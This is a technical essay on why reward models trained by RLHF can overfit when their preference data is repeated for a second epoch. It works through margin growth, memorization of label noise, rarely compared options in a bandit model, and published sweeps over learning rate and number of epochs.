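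Noisy labels normally restrict how large the margins can grow, but once a network memorizes those labels, the margins can grow without limit.

Experiments on small networks support the claim that networks learn the general pattern before they memorize wrong labels. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) tracked simple networks as they trained on data with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. At 20% corruption, the networks predicted the correct label for 96% of the corrupted examples at epoch 5. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12, and test accuracy fell as memorization increased.

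*Reason to Rote* (2025) found the same order in language models learning arithmetic from data with some wrong answers. The models first gave correct answers even to the sums with wrong labels, and only later memorized the errors. At the end of training, they still solved new problems almost perfectly. Memorizing noise therefore doesn't always damage what a model has learned, at least when the underlying rule is as exact as addition, but human preferences follow no rule that exact.

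Networks don't always fit clean labels before noisy ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning arithmetic fitted the noisy labels first, and larger networks memorized faster. Each gradient step used the whole dataset, whereas reward models train on small batches, so the result may not carry over to them.

Im and Li proved that, early in training, error on new comparisons stays close to zero until the share of flipped labels gets near one half, if the preferences are clearly separated and there is enough data. The proof assumes idealized internal states and covers only training short enough that the loss remains within a constant factor of its starting value. It concerns DPO and related methods, not reward models, but the losses are similar. Short training can therefore tolerate a lot of noise, which fits the success of training for one epoch.

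### Why the second pass could be different

During the first epoch, every batch is new to the model. The loss on a batch just before the gradient step is in effect a held-out loss, and the step works to reduce it. If the margins are too large for the model's true accuracy, the pairs it gets wrong push them back down. In the 70% example, the pushes balance at a margin of 0.85, exactly where held-out loss is lowest. (This assumes that no response returns within the epoch.)

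In the second epoch the model has already trained on each comparison, so it gets more of them right than it would on new data. Fewer pairs push back, and the margins grow. Suppose the model still orders 70% of new pairs correctly but memorizes more and more of its training labels, with margins of the same size on both:

| Accuracy on training pairs | Margin that minimizes training loss | Training loss | Held-out loss |
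|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 85% | 1.73 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.06 | 1.39 |

The result is reward overfitting, although held-out accuracy does not change. This can happen even if the model doesn't fit every label. Real margins vary from pair to pair and tend to be larger on memorized pairs, so the table probably overstates the rise in held-out loss. It still shows how a second pass could raise that loss much faster than the logarithmic growth in the theorem.

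### Measurements of memorization in reward models

*Command A* (2025), a report by the Canadian AI company Cohere on its language model for businesses, says that high memorization in reward models causes "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data". The report doesn't give figures for the collapse or name the measure that collapsed. Cohere's recipe uses soft labels, with a target of 0.999 even for its most reliable comparisons. If the run that collapsed also used soft labels, its margins couldn't have grown without limit, although a target of 0.999 still allows a margin of 6.9.

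The most direct measurement comes from Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model on 25 random subsets of a dataset, so that each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five. For each comparison they calculated

memorization = average probability of the correct order when trained on it − average probability when not

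A comparison that scores 0.9 when included and 0.6 when left out has a memorization of 0.3. The measurements covered two datasets, with about 58,000 and 137,000 comparisons.

The reward models did better on almost every comparison when they had trained on it. But they also got most comparisons right without training on them, and heavily memorized comparisons were rare. Memorization was greatest where people strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the models enlarge margins on easy pairs because this is a safe way to reduce the total loss. For one of the datasets, the training objective included the strength of each preference, which may have encouraged this, but the pattern also appeared in the other dataset, where the objective didn't include preference strength.

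These results fit the growth of margins better than the memorization of noisy labels, though there was some sign of memorization too. The reward models learned to favor the style of particular chatbots, and memorized the cases where people had preferred a response from a less popular chatbot.

Xie and colleagues explain that easy pairs can dominate training because the gradient from a comparison with margin m has size σ(−m) · ‖∇m‖, and the second factor grows with the distance between the two responses' internal states. Suppose a correctly ordered pair has a margin of 2 and a distance of 10, while a wrongly ordered pair has a margin of −1 and a distance of 1. Their gradient sizes are then proportional to 1.19 and 0.73, so the correctly ordered pair has more influence on the weights. A refusal and a compliant answer are far apart, while two programs that differ by one bug are close together,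 so training can keep enlarging the margin on the first pair while barely correcting a wrong ordering of the second.

They confirmed on RewardBench that pairs with similar margins produced larger gradients when their internal states were further apart. Rescaling each pair's gradient to offset this distance raised a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reasoning comparisons from 75.4% to 80.7%. The distribution of the training signal across pairs evidently affects accuracy, although this experiment didn't vary the number of epochs.

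Other researchers have added noise on purpose. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry reward models got steadily worse as more labels were flipped, and performed at chance when half were. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained for five epochs still averaged 75.7% on RewardBench when half its labels were arbitrary, compared with 84.3% without added noise. The results differ partly because flipping half the labels leaves no information in them, while making half arbitrary makes only about a quarter wrong, since an arbitrary label is right about half the time. *Beyond Binary Preferences* also used a loss designed for graded preferences, so its result may not hold for the Bradley–Terry loss.

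### Five epochs without a large fall in accuracy

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, give some of the clearest evidence that extra epochs can leave accuracy largely unharmed. To study why RLHF makes responses longer, they trained reward models from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on three datasets: 18,000 comparisons of answers to general questions, 100,000 of technical answers and 40,000 of conversations. They normally stopped when held-out accuracy stopped rising, usually after one or two epochs. They also trained for five epochs to study how individual comparisons changed during training, and noted that accuracy "doesn't go down significantly even at that point".

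This is what we would expect from the 70% example, but it doesn't confirm the explanation, because Singhal and colleagues didn't report held-out loss for these runs. They also used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, which may have limited memorization. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 reward models, by contrast, lost accuracy on RewardBench with longer training. Inflated margins alone can't explain that loss, since scaling up the scores doesn't change the rankings.

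Singhal and colleagues averaged each training comparison's margin over epochs 2 to 5 of the five-epoch runs and found that most of the averages were close to zero. If the reward models had memorized most of their labels, these margins should have been clearly positive. The large margins mostly followed response length. When a model strongly favored the response that labelers had rejected, that response was nearly always the longer one. In these runs, the confident mistakes seem to have come more from applying a crude rule too widely, that longer responses are better, than from memorizing labels. Such mistakes would also raise held-out loss on pairs in which people prefer the shorter response.

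## Rarely compared responses: a small model of the problem

Label noise does the most damage where there are few labels. Mistakes mostly average out when labelers compare the same two responses 1,000 times, but if they compare them only once and make a mistake, the wrong label is the only evidence about that pair. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu and colleagues argue that this imbalance causes both reward overfitting and reward overoptimization. They blame the "inadequacy of the cross-entropy loss for long-tailed preference datasets", meaning the Bradley–Terry loss on data where many options appear only rarely. They called this the root cause of both failures in the preprint, but wrote more cautiously of "potential reasons" in the abstract of the published version.

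### A table of options

The argument uses a multi-armed bandit, a simple model of choice among K options, where each option k has a fixed true reward r\*(k). The model has no prompts, texts or neural networks. The reward model is a table with one adjustable score per option, and the policy is a set of probabilities for choosing among the options. Each comparison draws a pair of options a and a′ with probability μ(a, a′), and its label follows the Bradley–Terry model with the true rewards as scores. The maximum-likelihood estimate r̂ is the set of scores that minimizes the average Bradley–Terry loss.

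Suppose three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times, but options 1 and 3 only once. Option 1 should win 73.1% of the time against either of the others.

| Pair | Comparisons | True margin | Maximum-likelihood margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 over option 2 | 1,000, of which option 1 wins 731 | 1 | log(731/269), or about 1.00 |
| Option 1 over option 3 | 1 | 1 | +∞ if option 1 wins, −∞ if option 3 wins |

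Option 3 wins its only comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, raising its score always lowers the loss, because no other comparison involves it. The maximum-likelihood estimate therefore places option 3 infinitely far above option 1.

This weakness of the Bradley–Terry model has been known since 1957, when Lester Ford worked out when finite scores exist. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes the condition using a graph, with an arrow from each option to every option it has beaten at least once. Finite scores exist only if you can get from every option to every other by following arrows. In the example, an arrow leads from option 3 to option 1, but none leads back. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes, it isn't enough for the comparisons to connect all the options. Butler and Whelan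 write in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that when the condition fails, some estimated probabilities can be exactly 0 or 1.

### Overfitting with any amount of data

More data solves the problem if the mix of comparisons stays the same. Theorem 2.1 in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, a standard result, covers any fixed μ whose comparisons connect all the options. For any ε > 0,

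P(largest error in any score ≥ ε) → 0 as n → ∞

where n is the number of comparisons and one score stays at zero, because only differences matter. If one comparison in a thousand involves option 3, a million comparisons will include it about a thousand times.

Theorem 2.2 lets the data become more lopsided as they grow. Zhu and colleagues set μ(1, 2) = 1 − 1/n and μ(1, 3) = 1/n, so that option 3 appears about once however large the dataset is. Let L(r) be the expected Bradley–Terry loss of scores r on new comparisons from the same source. Then for any n above 500, and any number C, however large,

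P(L(r̂) − L(r\*) ≥ C) ≥ 0.09

The chance that the data include exactly one comparison between options 1 and 3 is n · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which is at least 0.36. Option 3 wins that comparison with probability 1/(1 + e), which is more than 0.26, so both happen with probability more than 0.09. When they do, option 3 gets an infinite score, and the expected loss is infinite because option 1 would win most new comparisons between them.

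The 9% figure understates the probability of an infinite expected loss. The expected loss is also infinite if option 1 wins the single comparison, since the model then gives option 3 no chance of winning. If we count every case in which all the comparisons between options 1 and 3 go the same way, the probability is about 51%.

But the loss becomes infinite only if training never stops. With finite scores, one rare option barely affects held-out loss, because it is just as rare in the held-out data. If training had scored option 3 higher than option 1 by 5, the expected loss in the example would rise by only about 0.003. The margin would have to be about 138 for the loss to rise by 0.1. Rare options can therefore explain the obvious deterioration OpenAI reported only if, together, they appear in many comparisons. Suppose half of the held-out comparisons were between option 1 and options that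 had each appeared once in training, and training had scored the winner of each of those single comparisons 5 higher than the loser. The loss would then rise by about 0.7.

### What happens to the policy

A single rare option can do much more harm to a policy. Corollary 2.3 considers a policy that simply picks the option with the highest score. With probability at least 0.09,

r\*(best option) − r\*(chosen option) ≥ 1

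which is the largest possible shortfall in this example.

This can happen even when the scores are finite. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy chooses each option with probability proportional to π₀(a) · exp(r̂(a)/β), where π₀ is the starting policy. Suppose the learned scores for the three options are 1, 0 and 2, and the starting policy chooses them 49.5%, 49.5% and 1% of the time. The true expected reward equals the probability of choosing option 1, which is 70% at β = 1 and 78% at β = 0.5, but falls to 47% at β = 0.25 and 2% at β = 0.125. As the penalty weakens, true quality rises and then collapses, as it does in reward overoptimization.

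Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, proved a similar result for DPO and related methods with scores between 0 and 1. In their three-option problem, more than half of the data covers the best option, yet the trained policy falls short by more than 0.15 with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 0.099. This bound comes from multiplying the two probabilities in the proof of Theorem 2.2. Neither limiting the scores nor keeping the policy close to its starting point therefore removes the problem.

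Rashidinejad and Tian also proved that the opposite mistake can happen. A good option that labelers rarely compare may lose by chance, and training then steers the policy away from it, even if the starting policy was already the best available.

### One gradient step

Why would stopping early help? At the start of training, all the scores are equal, so every comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with the same strength. After one gradient step on the whole dataset, each score is proportional to wins minus losses. This is Theorem 3.1:

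r̂(a) − r̂(a′) = α · [(wins of a − losses of a) − (wins of a′ − losses of a′)]

Here α is proportional to the learning rate. If option 3 wins its single comparison, the counts are:

| Option | True reward | Wins | Losses | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 731 | 270 | 461 |
| 2 | 0 | 269 | 731 | −462 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Option 1 still ranks first, but options 2 and 3 end up far apart even though they have the same true reward. According to Zhu and colleagues, training for only one or two epochs works well because an option with few comparisons can't gain a large score in a single step, however those comparisons turn out.

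They describe this as penalizing options that labelers have rarely seen, but it would be more accurate to say that one step leaves those options near the middle. Option 3 ranks above option 2 because of one lucky win. Good options can also rank too low. An option that won all 10 of its comparisons would have a net count of 10 and rank below one that won 600 out of 1,000, which would have a net count of 200.

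### From one step to one epoch

An epoch consists of many steps (about 520 for InstructGPT), and the pushes are equal only at the first step. We can train the three-option table more realistically by taking one step per comparison, with a learning rate of 0.01. By the end of the first epoch, the margin between options 1 and 2 is close to its true value of 1, while option 3 has received a single push of about 0.006. The scores are roughly 0.5, −0.5 and 0.01. A full epoch therefore estimates the margin between the common pair better than Theorem 3.1 would suggest, but it still hardly changes the rare option's score.

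Each further epoch raises option 3's score again on the same evidence. It overtakes option 1 after about 60 epochs, or about six if the learning rate is 0.1. The bandit therefore reproduces the order of events, with common comparisons learned before rare mistakes take over, but it doesn't explain why the turning point would be the second epoch.

A neural network could reach that point faster. How far one step moves a margin depends partly on ‖∇m‖², which is exactly 2 in the table because each comparison affects two scores, but can be far larger in a network. A network's shared weights also let comparisons influence one another, so a thousand comparisons between options 1 and 2 might change option 3's score, which would stay the same in the table. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) analyzes DPO over many steps and finds that two examples affect each other's margins more when their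 internal representations are highly correlated.

### What "rarely compared" means for text

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that in real preference data, labelers typically compare each response only once, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A public chatbot leaderboard easily meets that requirement. The paper describes one that ranked 130 models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. The bandit is a much better model of such a leaderboard than of a reward model.

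If a reward model learned a separate score for every text, maximum likelihood would push each winner's score infinitely far above its loser's, and the model couldn't score new responses. The scores would still diverge with InstructGPT's rankings, because the top response in each ranking wins all its comparisons. Real reward models predict preferences between new responses, so they must be learning features that many responses share. If "rarely compared" only means that a text appears once, it applies to nearly every text and can't explain why some scores are wrong.

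The account makes more sense if an option stands for a kind of response. A response is then poorly covered if few training responses produce similar internal states in the model, whether or not its exact text appeared in the data. Zhu and colleagues suggest this when they refer to samples "whose representation is covered well in the dataset".

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, provide a way to measure this. If h is the reward model's last internal state for a response, their uncertainty estimate is

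U = b · √(hᵀ M⁻¹ h), where M = λI + Σ hᵢhᵢᵀ

The sum runs over all the training responses, b depends on the desired confidence level, and λ is a constant that keeps M invertible. Suppose 1,000 training responses have internal states of length 1 that point in the same direction, and one more has an internal state of length 1 at right angles to the others. With λ = 1, the square root is about 0.03 for a new response in the common direction and 0.71 for one in the rare direction. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide network, but in a test where the true rewards were known, the estimate tracked how far the learned rewards had drifted from the true ones.

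Some evidence suggests that real reward models are less reliable on unusual responses. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) examined how reward models score many sampled answers to reasoning problems. For most questions, the highest-scoring wrong answers appeared fewer than five times among the samples. This fits with poor coverage, though part of the effect may be chance, because if most distinct wrong answers are rare, the highest-scoring one will often be rare too.

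Click prediction is a closer parallel to the second-epoch problem. Zhang and colleagues linked the abrupt drop in click-prediction performance to rare inputs. They hypothesize that the first epoch changes the network's representations of the items it has trained on, and that the upper layers quickly fit the changed representations when the second epoch begins. This would cause overfitting much sooner than in the bandit, because the whole upper part of the network can fit the change at once.

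Verhoeven and colleagues found that memorization was greatest on easy pairs with a strong human preference. This is harder to reconcile with the rare-comparison account. If rare comparisons were the main problem, we might expect memorization to concentrate on unusual or ambiguous pairs. Their reward models also relied too heavily on simple cues, such as length and compliance with the request, when judging unseen pairs.

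Such cues point to bias, or systematic error, whereas the bandit example is about variance, the chance error that comes from having few labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may also contribute. If labelers preferred option 2 to option 1 in 60% of 1,000 comparisons because it was longer, more comparisons would only confirm the mistake. Option 2 would rank above option 1 both after one gradient step and after full training. But a bias that the held-out labels share can't by itself make held-out loss rise, so it better explains why policies go wrong than why reward models overfit.

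### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

One response to uncertain scores is to distrust them. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proposed pessimistic maximum likelihood, which trains the policy on the low end of each score's confidence interval:

pessimistic score = maximum-likelihood score − width of the uncertainty

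In the three-option example, if we measure uncertainty relative to option 1, the width is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons, which is about 0.03 for option 2 and 1 for option 3. Suppose a limit on the scores keeps option 3 at most 3 above option 1. Subtracting four times the width then lowers option 3 by 4, putting it below option 1, but lowers option 2 by only 0.13.

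Zhu and colleagues proved in the 2023 paper that, for reward models linear in fixed features, the resulting policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, if the data cover the best responses well. They also built a four-option problem in which ordinary maximum likelihood falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however large n is.

The guarantee depends on limiting the scores. If option 3's score is infinite, subtracting a finite penalty doesn't change it. Even with finite limits, the guarantee weakens exponentially as the permitted range widens. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu and colleagues simulated the bandit without limits and found that pessimistic maximum likelihood had both overfitting and overoptimization. They suggested the missing limits as a possible reason.

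Neural reward models often have no such limits, and their confidence intervals are hard to calculate. Applying the exact equivalent of the linear method to a 6-billion-parameter model would require a matrix with 3.6 × 10¹⁹ entries. Using only the last internal state makes the calculation practical, since a state with 8,192 dimensions requires a matrix with about 67 million entries. But this treats the internal states as fixed features, even though training on the comparisons also shaped them.

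Another approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) show that common ways of combining the scores, such as taking the average or the minimum, are limiting cases of one formula. They also calculate that with five models, the estimated variance has a relative error of about 71%. Ensembles take more memory and computation, and they can miss mistakes that all the models share. If every model has learned that longer answers are better, they will agree in giving a long, bad answer a high score.

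*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies pessimism to best-of-N sampling by choosing the response with the highest lower bound on its reward instead of the highest score. The KL penalty is a cruder form of pessimism. These methods can make a policy less likely to exploit a reward model's mistakes, but they don't prevent overfitting, because they correct the scores only after the reward model is trained.

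## How learning rate and training length changed held-out accuracy

OpenAI and Meta never published results for a second epoch of reward-model training, but other researchers have compared one epoch with two or three. Their results don't consistently favor one epoch. A second epoch raised held-out accuracy by more than three points in some runs and lowered it by almost three in others. The learning rate accounts for much of the difference.

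### The RewardBench 2 sweep

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) reported in *RewardBench 2* that training for more than one epoch can help, although the accepted practice is to train for only one. They built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, mostly unreleased questions from real chatbot users, and trained 120 reward models to study how training choices affected benchmark scores.

The benchmark has six domains. In five of them (factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety and staying on topic), each prompt comes with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model has to give the good one the highest score. Random guessing is right 25% of the time. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several equally correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the gap between the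 two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

The epoch sweep covered three learning rates and two starting models, the supervised version of Tulu 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The comparisons came from the Tulu collection, which has about 270,000 judged by GPT-4o, and the Skywork collection, which has about 80,000 that its developers selected from existing datasets.

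| Starting model | Comparisons | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tulu | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

With Tulu 3 and the Tulu comparisons, a second epoch raised held-out accuracy by about three points at the two lower learning rates, and a third either added nothing or reversed part of that gain. At the highest rate, each extra epoch lowered accuracy by about three points. Accuracy at that rate was already lower after one epoch, at 55.6 against 60.0, so steps that are too large can damage a reward model even when no data repeats.

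Some of the smaller differences could be chance. Malik and colleagues list two Tulu reward models trained for one epoch on the same data at the same learning rate, which scored 60.0 and 59.1, and a similarly matched pair of Llama models, which scored 72.9 and 71.9. Differences of about a point, including the second-epoch gains for Skywork and Qwen, therefore don't mean much. The larger gains look real. A version of Tulu 3 8B that had already gone through reinforcement learning also improved with a second epoch, scoring 64.8 after one epoch and 68.7 after two when trained on both collections at a learning rate of 0.000001.

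Qwen's average score changed little with a second epoch, but its scores in some domains changed a lot. Ties rose from 47.5 to 62.4, while math fell from 70.5 to 64.5 and safety from 88.0 to 78.4. Two domains improved and four got worse. A developer who cared mostly about safety would have stopped after one epoch.

After these runs, Malik and colleagues dropped three epochs and tried only one and two. They then picked the best reward model for each of 18 combinations of starting model and data. Eight of these models had trained for two epochs and the other ten for one, which is good evidence that one epoch isn't always best.

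Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. The Tulu model scored 60.0 after one epoch on 270,000 comparisons and 63.5 after a second epoch on the same data. Adding the 80,000 Skywork comparisons and training for one epoch raised the score to 67.9, with about a third fewer training examples than two epochs on the original data. Part of that gain comes from the content of the Skywork data, which was especially helpful for safety and staying on topic.

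### A sweep on comparisons from the same dataset

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran a similar sweep but measured accuracy on held-out examples from the dataset they trained on, which is closer to what OpenAI did with InstructGPT. The sweep used Gemma-7B, an open-weight model from Google, and UltraFeedback, a collection of comparisons judged by GPT-4.

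| Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 81.1% | 81.2% | +0.1 |
| 0.000005 | 81.4% | 80.9% | −0.5 |
| 0.00001 | 80.8% | 80.0% | −0.8 |

The second epoch didn't change held-out accuracy at the lowest learning rate, but it lowered accuracy more as the rate increased. Lin and colleagues report a similar pattern for a 2-billion-parameter model. They chose one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000005 for the rest of their experiments.

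These effects are all small. The worst setting was only 1.4 points below the best, and in the main experiments the accuracy of this kind of reward model varied by about 0.4 points (one standard deviation) between random seeds. The steady trend across the three learning rates is more convincing than any single row. An accuracy change this small would hardly have led OpenAI to call the deterioration in InstructGPT's second epoch obvious, but OpenAI was describing validation loss, which can rise a lot while accuracy barely changes.

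### Learning rate times epochs

Why would the effect of a second epoch depend on the learning rate? Both settings help determine how far training moves the network's weights. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by that gradient's typical size, so a single step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most. Over T steps with learning rates η₁ to η_T, this gives an approximate limit:

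total change in one weight ≤ η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

A weight gets close to the limit if its gradient keeps pointing the same way. If the direction is random from step to step, most of the movement cancels, and 10,000 steps move the weight only about as far as 100 steps in the same direction.

For a fixed dataset, batch size and schedule shape, the sum of the learning rates over all training steps is proportional to the peak rate times the number of epochs. This table therefore orders both sweeps by that product, with 1 meaning one epoch at a peak rate of 0.000001. The two columns use different data and batches, so the same product doesn't mean the same amount of training in both.

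| Peak rate × epochs | RewardBench 2 score, Tulu 3 on Tulu data | Held-out accuracy, Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2 | 81.1% |
| 2 | 60.1 | 81.2% |
| 3 | 60.0 (one epoch), 60.0 (three epochs) | |
| 5 | | 81.4% |
| 6 | 63.5 | |
| 9 | 61.9 | |
| 10 | | 80.8% (one epoch), 80.9% (two epochs) |
| 20 | 55.6 | 80.0% |
| 40 | 52.9 | |
| 60 | 49.8 | |

Both columns rise to a peak and then fall. Each also contains a pair of settings with the same product of learning rate and number of epochs, but different numbers of epochs. On RewardBench 2, one epoch at a learning rate of 0.000003 and three epochs at 0.000001 both scored 60.0. On UltraFeedback, one epoch at 0.00001 and two at 0.000005 scored within 0.1 points of each other.

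Ouyang and colleagues' account of InstructGPT lacked this comparison, which suggests that, on these two measures, the total amount of training matters and repetition makes little difference. The evidence is thin, though, because there are only two pairs, and run-to-run variation could hide a one-point difference in the first.

The rearranged table also weakens the case for a second epoch. The best RewardBench 2 score in the Tulu 3 runs, 63.5, came from two epochs at 0.000003, a product of 6 millionths. One epoch at 0.000006 would have the same product and take half the computation. Malik and colleagues tested no rate between 0.000003 and 0.00002, so two epochs may have scored highest only because the best rate for one epoch was in that untested range.

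In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues improved a reward model's accuracy without more training. They took the difference in weights between the finished reward model and the model it started from, then extended that difference by a factor of 1.52. Accuracy on the original RewardBench rose from 93.7% to 94.1%. They tried nearly 30 factors, so some of the gain may come from choosing one that scored best by chance. But the result suggests that their single epoch at a low learning rate didn't move the weights quite far enough.

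### How much of a second epoch is repetition

Because the learning rate usually decays over the whole run, adding a second epoch also changes the learning rates in the first. The next table shows the sum of the learning rates for each epoch, ignoring warm-up. A value of 1.00 means training at the peak rate for a whole epoch.

| Schedule | One-epoch run | First pass of a two-epoch run | Second pass |
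|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Linear decay to zero over the whole run | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Cosine decay to zero over the whole run | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Cosine decay, restarted each epoch | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose a developer using cosine decay trains for two epochs instead of one, with the same peak rate. If the peak rate and the length of an epoch are both set to 1, the sum of the learning rates doubles from 0.50 to 1.00. Because the rate now falls more slowly, 0.32 of the extra 0.50 comes in the first epoch, when every comparison is still new, and only 0.18 comes in the second. A two-epoch run could therefore beat a one-epoch run mainly because its learning rate was higher during the first epoch.

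If the learning rate is constant or restarts each epoch, adding a second epoch increases the learning rate summed over all steps, and that whole increase occurs on repeated data. Two developers could compare one epoch with two at the same peak learning rate and reach opposite conclusions because they used different schedules.

### Predicting human preferences

RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can tell a right answer from a wrong one, or a response that follows an instruction from one that doesn't. InstructGPT's validation set instead tested agreement with people's preferences.

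Malik and colleagues also scored some of their reward models on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part of this benchmark consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. Six of the scored models started from the supervised Tulu 3 8B and trained on the unaltered Tulu comparisons:

| Learning rate | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | Human votes in PPE |
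|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 1 | 60.0 | 63.5 |
| 0.000003 (another run) | 1 | 59.1 | 63.4 |
| 0.00002 | 1 | 55.6 | 62.5 |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| 0.00002 | 3 | 49.8 | 59.5 |

On the human votes, the number of epochs seems to matter more than the learning rate. The three one-epoch models scored between 62.5 and 63.5 even though their learning rates differed almost sevenfold. Both three-epoch models scored lower, at 60.6 and 59.5.

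The matched pair that tied on RewardBench 2 scored differently here. One epoch at a learning rate of 0.000003 scored 63.5, and three epochs at a third of that rate scored 60.6. The second one-epoch run scored 63.4, so run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain the gap. Repeating the data seems to have lowered the score.

In two other pairs, a second epoch barely changed accuracy on the human votes. The version of Tulu 3 that gained 3.9 points on RewardBench 2 went from 61.9 to 61.8, and the model trained on Skywork comparisons went from 61.0 to 61.1.

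I would treat this pattern only as a strong hint, because it rests on a handful of models and the human votes are an insensitive test in some respects. A reward model that Malik and colleagues deliberately trained on flipped preferences still scored 62.2 on the human votes, but only 42.0 on RewardBench 2.

### Why InstructGPT's result can still be right

OpenAI's report and the RewardBench 2 sweep can both be correct, partly because they use different measures. Inflated margins raise validation loss but leave a RewardBench 2 score unchanged, even in Ties, because all the gaps grow together. A second epoch that inflated the margins and slightly improved the rankings would look harmful by OpenAI's validation loss and helpful by Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 scores.

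The test data also differ, since InstructGPT's validation comparisons came from the same source as its training data, while RewardBench 2 has new prompts and responses from 20 different models. A change in training can raise accuracy on familiar data and lower it on unfamiliar data. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on only 8,000 comparisons. Fine-tuning the network gave 66.1% accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset, while freezing the network and training only the head gave 62.2%. But on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, fine-tuning did worse, at 65.1% against 68.8%.

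The labels may also matter. A single language model judged the comparisons in both the Tulu and UltraFeedback collections. Its judgments can be wrong, but they are probably more consistent than those of InstructGPT's labelers, who often disagreed. More consistent labels leave fewer contradictions for a reward model to memorize on a second pass. Nobody in these projects tested this directly by repeating a sweep with human and AI labels for the same responses.

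OpenAI may also have started from a better learning rate. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that changing the rate by up to 50% made little difference, as we would expect if it was already near its best value. From there, doubling the training can only leave performance unchanged or reduce it. A reward model whose learning rate is too low for one epoch, like the Tulu model that scored 57.2, can still improve with more training.

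### Data size, model size and adapters

Total weight movement can't be the only thing that matters, because how much a reward model can tolerate before overfitting depends heavily on the data. The number of steps in one epoch times the peak learning rate, a rough measure of this movement, is about 0.0047 for InstructGPT's reward model and at most 0.00016 for Nvidia's HelpSteer2 models. Nvidia still found that a longer run overfit, after roughly a thirtieth of the movement that OpenAI's model had in its one useful epoch. Nvidia's dataset was so small that a second pass began very soon.

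The RewardBench 2 results are weaker evidence of the same thing. At the same learning rate, the score had stopped rising by the third pass over 80,000 Skywork comparisons, but was still rising during the second pass over 270,000 Tulu comparisons. Three passes over the Skywork data is only 240,000 examples, fewer than one pass over the Tulu data. The drop on Skywork data was only 0.6 points, small enough to be due to chance.

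Nvidia's reward models were also much larger, at 70 billion parameters. With Adam, one step can change a comparison's margin m by roughly

η · (|∂m/∂w₁| + |∂m/∂w₂| + …)

where the sum runs over all the weights. A larger network has more terms in the sum, so the same learning rate can move its scores further. This is one reason developers use lower rates for larger models, as Meta did when it halved the rate for its 70-billion-parameter reward model. The sweeps say little about whether a second epoch helps at that size. Lin and colleagues used models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Malik and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models only with settings that had worked well on smaller ones.

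Developers can also limit how much of the network changes by using LoRA, which trains a pair of thin matrices alongside each large one. Yang and colleagues used matrices of rank 32. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, that means training about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

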